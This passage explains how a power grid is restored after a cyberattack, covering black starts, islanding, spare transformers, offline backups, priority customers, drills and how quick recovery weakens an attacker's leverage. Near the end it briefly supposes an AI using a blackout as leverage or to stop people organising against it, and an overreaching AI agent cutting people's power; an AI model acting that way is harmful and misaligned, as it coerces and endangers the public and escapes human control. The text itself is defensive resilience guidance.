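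A black start begins at a station that can start by itself, such as a hydroelectric dam or a gas turbine with its own diesel generator. Operators use it to energise a line to a larger station, which then starts up. They connect customers a block at a time, because the generators need some demand to run steadily but can't cope with too much at once. Operators may build up several of these powered areas, called islands, in different places. Before joining two islands, they have to match their frequency and voltage and wait until the two currents rise and fall together, or the connection could damage generators.

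A grid is easily destabilised while it is restarting. Suppose an island's generators are rated at 0.2 gigavolt-amperes in total and have an inertia constant of 4 seconds. If 20,000 homes using 1 kilowatt each disconnect together, the frequency starts to rise at 50 × 0.02 / (2 × 4 × 0.2), or about 0.6 hertz a second. That is four times as fast as when a million homes disconnected from the hypothetical full-size grid. An attack that would normally go unnoticed could therefore undo hours of restoration work, so operators should block remote switching of meters and other household devices until the grid is stable again.

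The operators also need to talk to each other, and telephone networks run on batteries that may last only a few hours. A plan that relies on video calls or cloud documents won't work in a blackout. The Australian agency advises keeping a printed copy of the isolation plan.

### Spares, backups and who comes first

Utilities keep spare transformers mainly for accidents, which seldom destroy more than one at a time. If a utility had one spare of each design, an attack that destroyed three of the same design would leave two substations without replacements until new ones were built. Utilities can share spares, but a transformer built for one pair of voltages won't necessarily fit a neighbour's substation, and such heavy equipment is difficult to move. Standard designs would make sharing easier. It is cheaper still to lock the relay settings so that an attacker can't destroy the transformers.

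Control computers are easier to replace if the utility has a clean copy of their software and settings. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 erased files that staff needed for the recovery, so at least one copy has to be offline, where an intruder can't reach it. The utility also needs some copies that are at least a year old, along with a record of what has changed since. If intruders have been in the system for six months, every copy from those months may contain their software, and restoring one could let them back in. The utility should practise rebuilding a computer from its copies, because people often discover that a backup is incomplete only when they need it.

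CISA and the Australian agency both tell operators to identify their critical customers in advance and decide how much power each needs. A hospital's need might be stated in megawatts, and a water company's in the gallons it has to supply each day. If a city's hospitals need 40 megawatts, its water works 25 and its telephone exchanges 10, 75 megawatts would keep the most important services going, even while most homes had no power.

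The first power may still have to go to other power stations, which need it to start, and to nuclear stations, which need it to keep cooling their reactors safely. A hospital with a working generator can wait a few hours if that speeds up the overall recovery, but only if someone knows how much fuel it has. Waterworks should also get power early, since a hospital can't run for long without water.

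Several companies will want the same technicians, fuel and spare parts. The Australian agency advises checking beforehand whether contracts give the utility priority. Government help may also be slow to organise. CSIS notes that CISA coordinates the American response to a major cyberattack but lacks clear authority to direct other agencies. CSIS recommends a physical operations centre where the agencies can meet, because digital communications may not work.

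Drills show whether any of this would work. The Australian agency recommends isolating all vital systems together in a test, because testing one at a time can miss something they all depend on. CISA also runs a national exercise, Cyber Storm, every two years. A tabletop discussion is cheap and can reveal that two utilities are counting on the same crew. Staff also need to go to substations and operate the equipment to find problems a discussion would miss, such as a rusted switch, though this takes time and carries some risk of causing a real outage. Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* notes that CI Fortify isn't binding, but the law firm expects it to be hard to ignore after an incident, so a utility that skipped the drills might then have to explain why.

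### Why fast recovery makes an attack less useful

Threatening a blackout gives an attacker less leverage if the utility can restore power quickly. Suppose an outage costs a region £5 million an hour. A three-day outage would cost £360 million, and a government might be tempted to pay a large ransom to prevent it. If the utility can restore power in six hours, the outage would cost £30 million. The largest ransom worth paying falls by the same proportion, while the attacker's costs and chance of punishment stay the same.

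An AI that wanted to use a blackout as leverage, or to stop people from organising against it, would gain less if power were restored quickly. An army that cuts the power for a ground attack also loses much of the benefit if power returns before its troops arrive. Fast recovery also reduces the harm when an overreaching AI agent cuts off people's electricity.

Restoring power quickly helps only if it stays on. If the utility reconnects customers while an intruder still controls the head-end or the control centre, the intruder can cut them off again and show that the threat remains. Finding every trace of an intruder can take months, and people can't wait that long for electricity. Staff can restore power sooner by running the substations under local control and keeping the compromised computers disconnected while investigators examine them.
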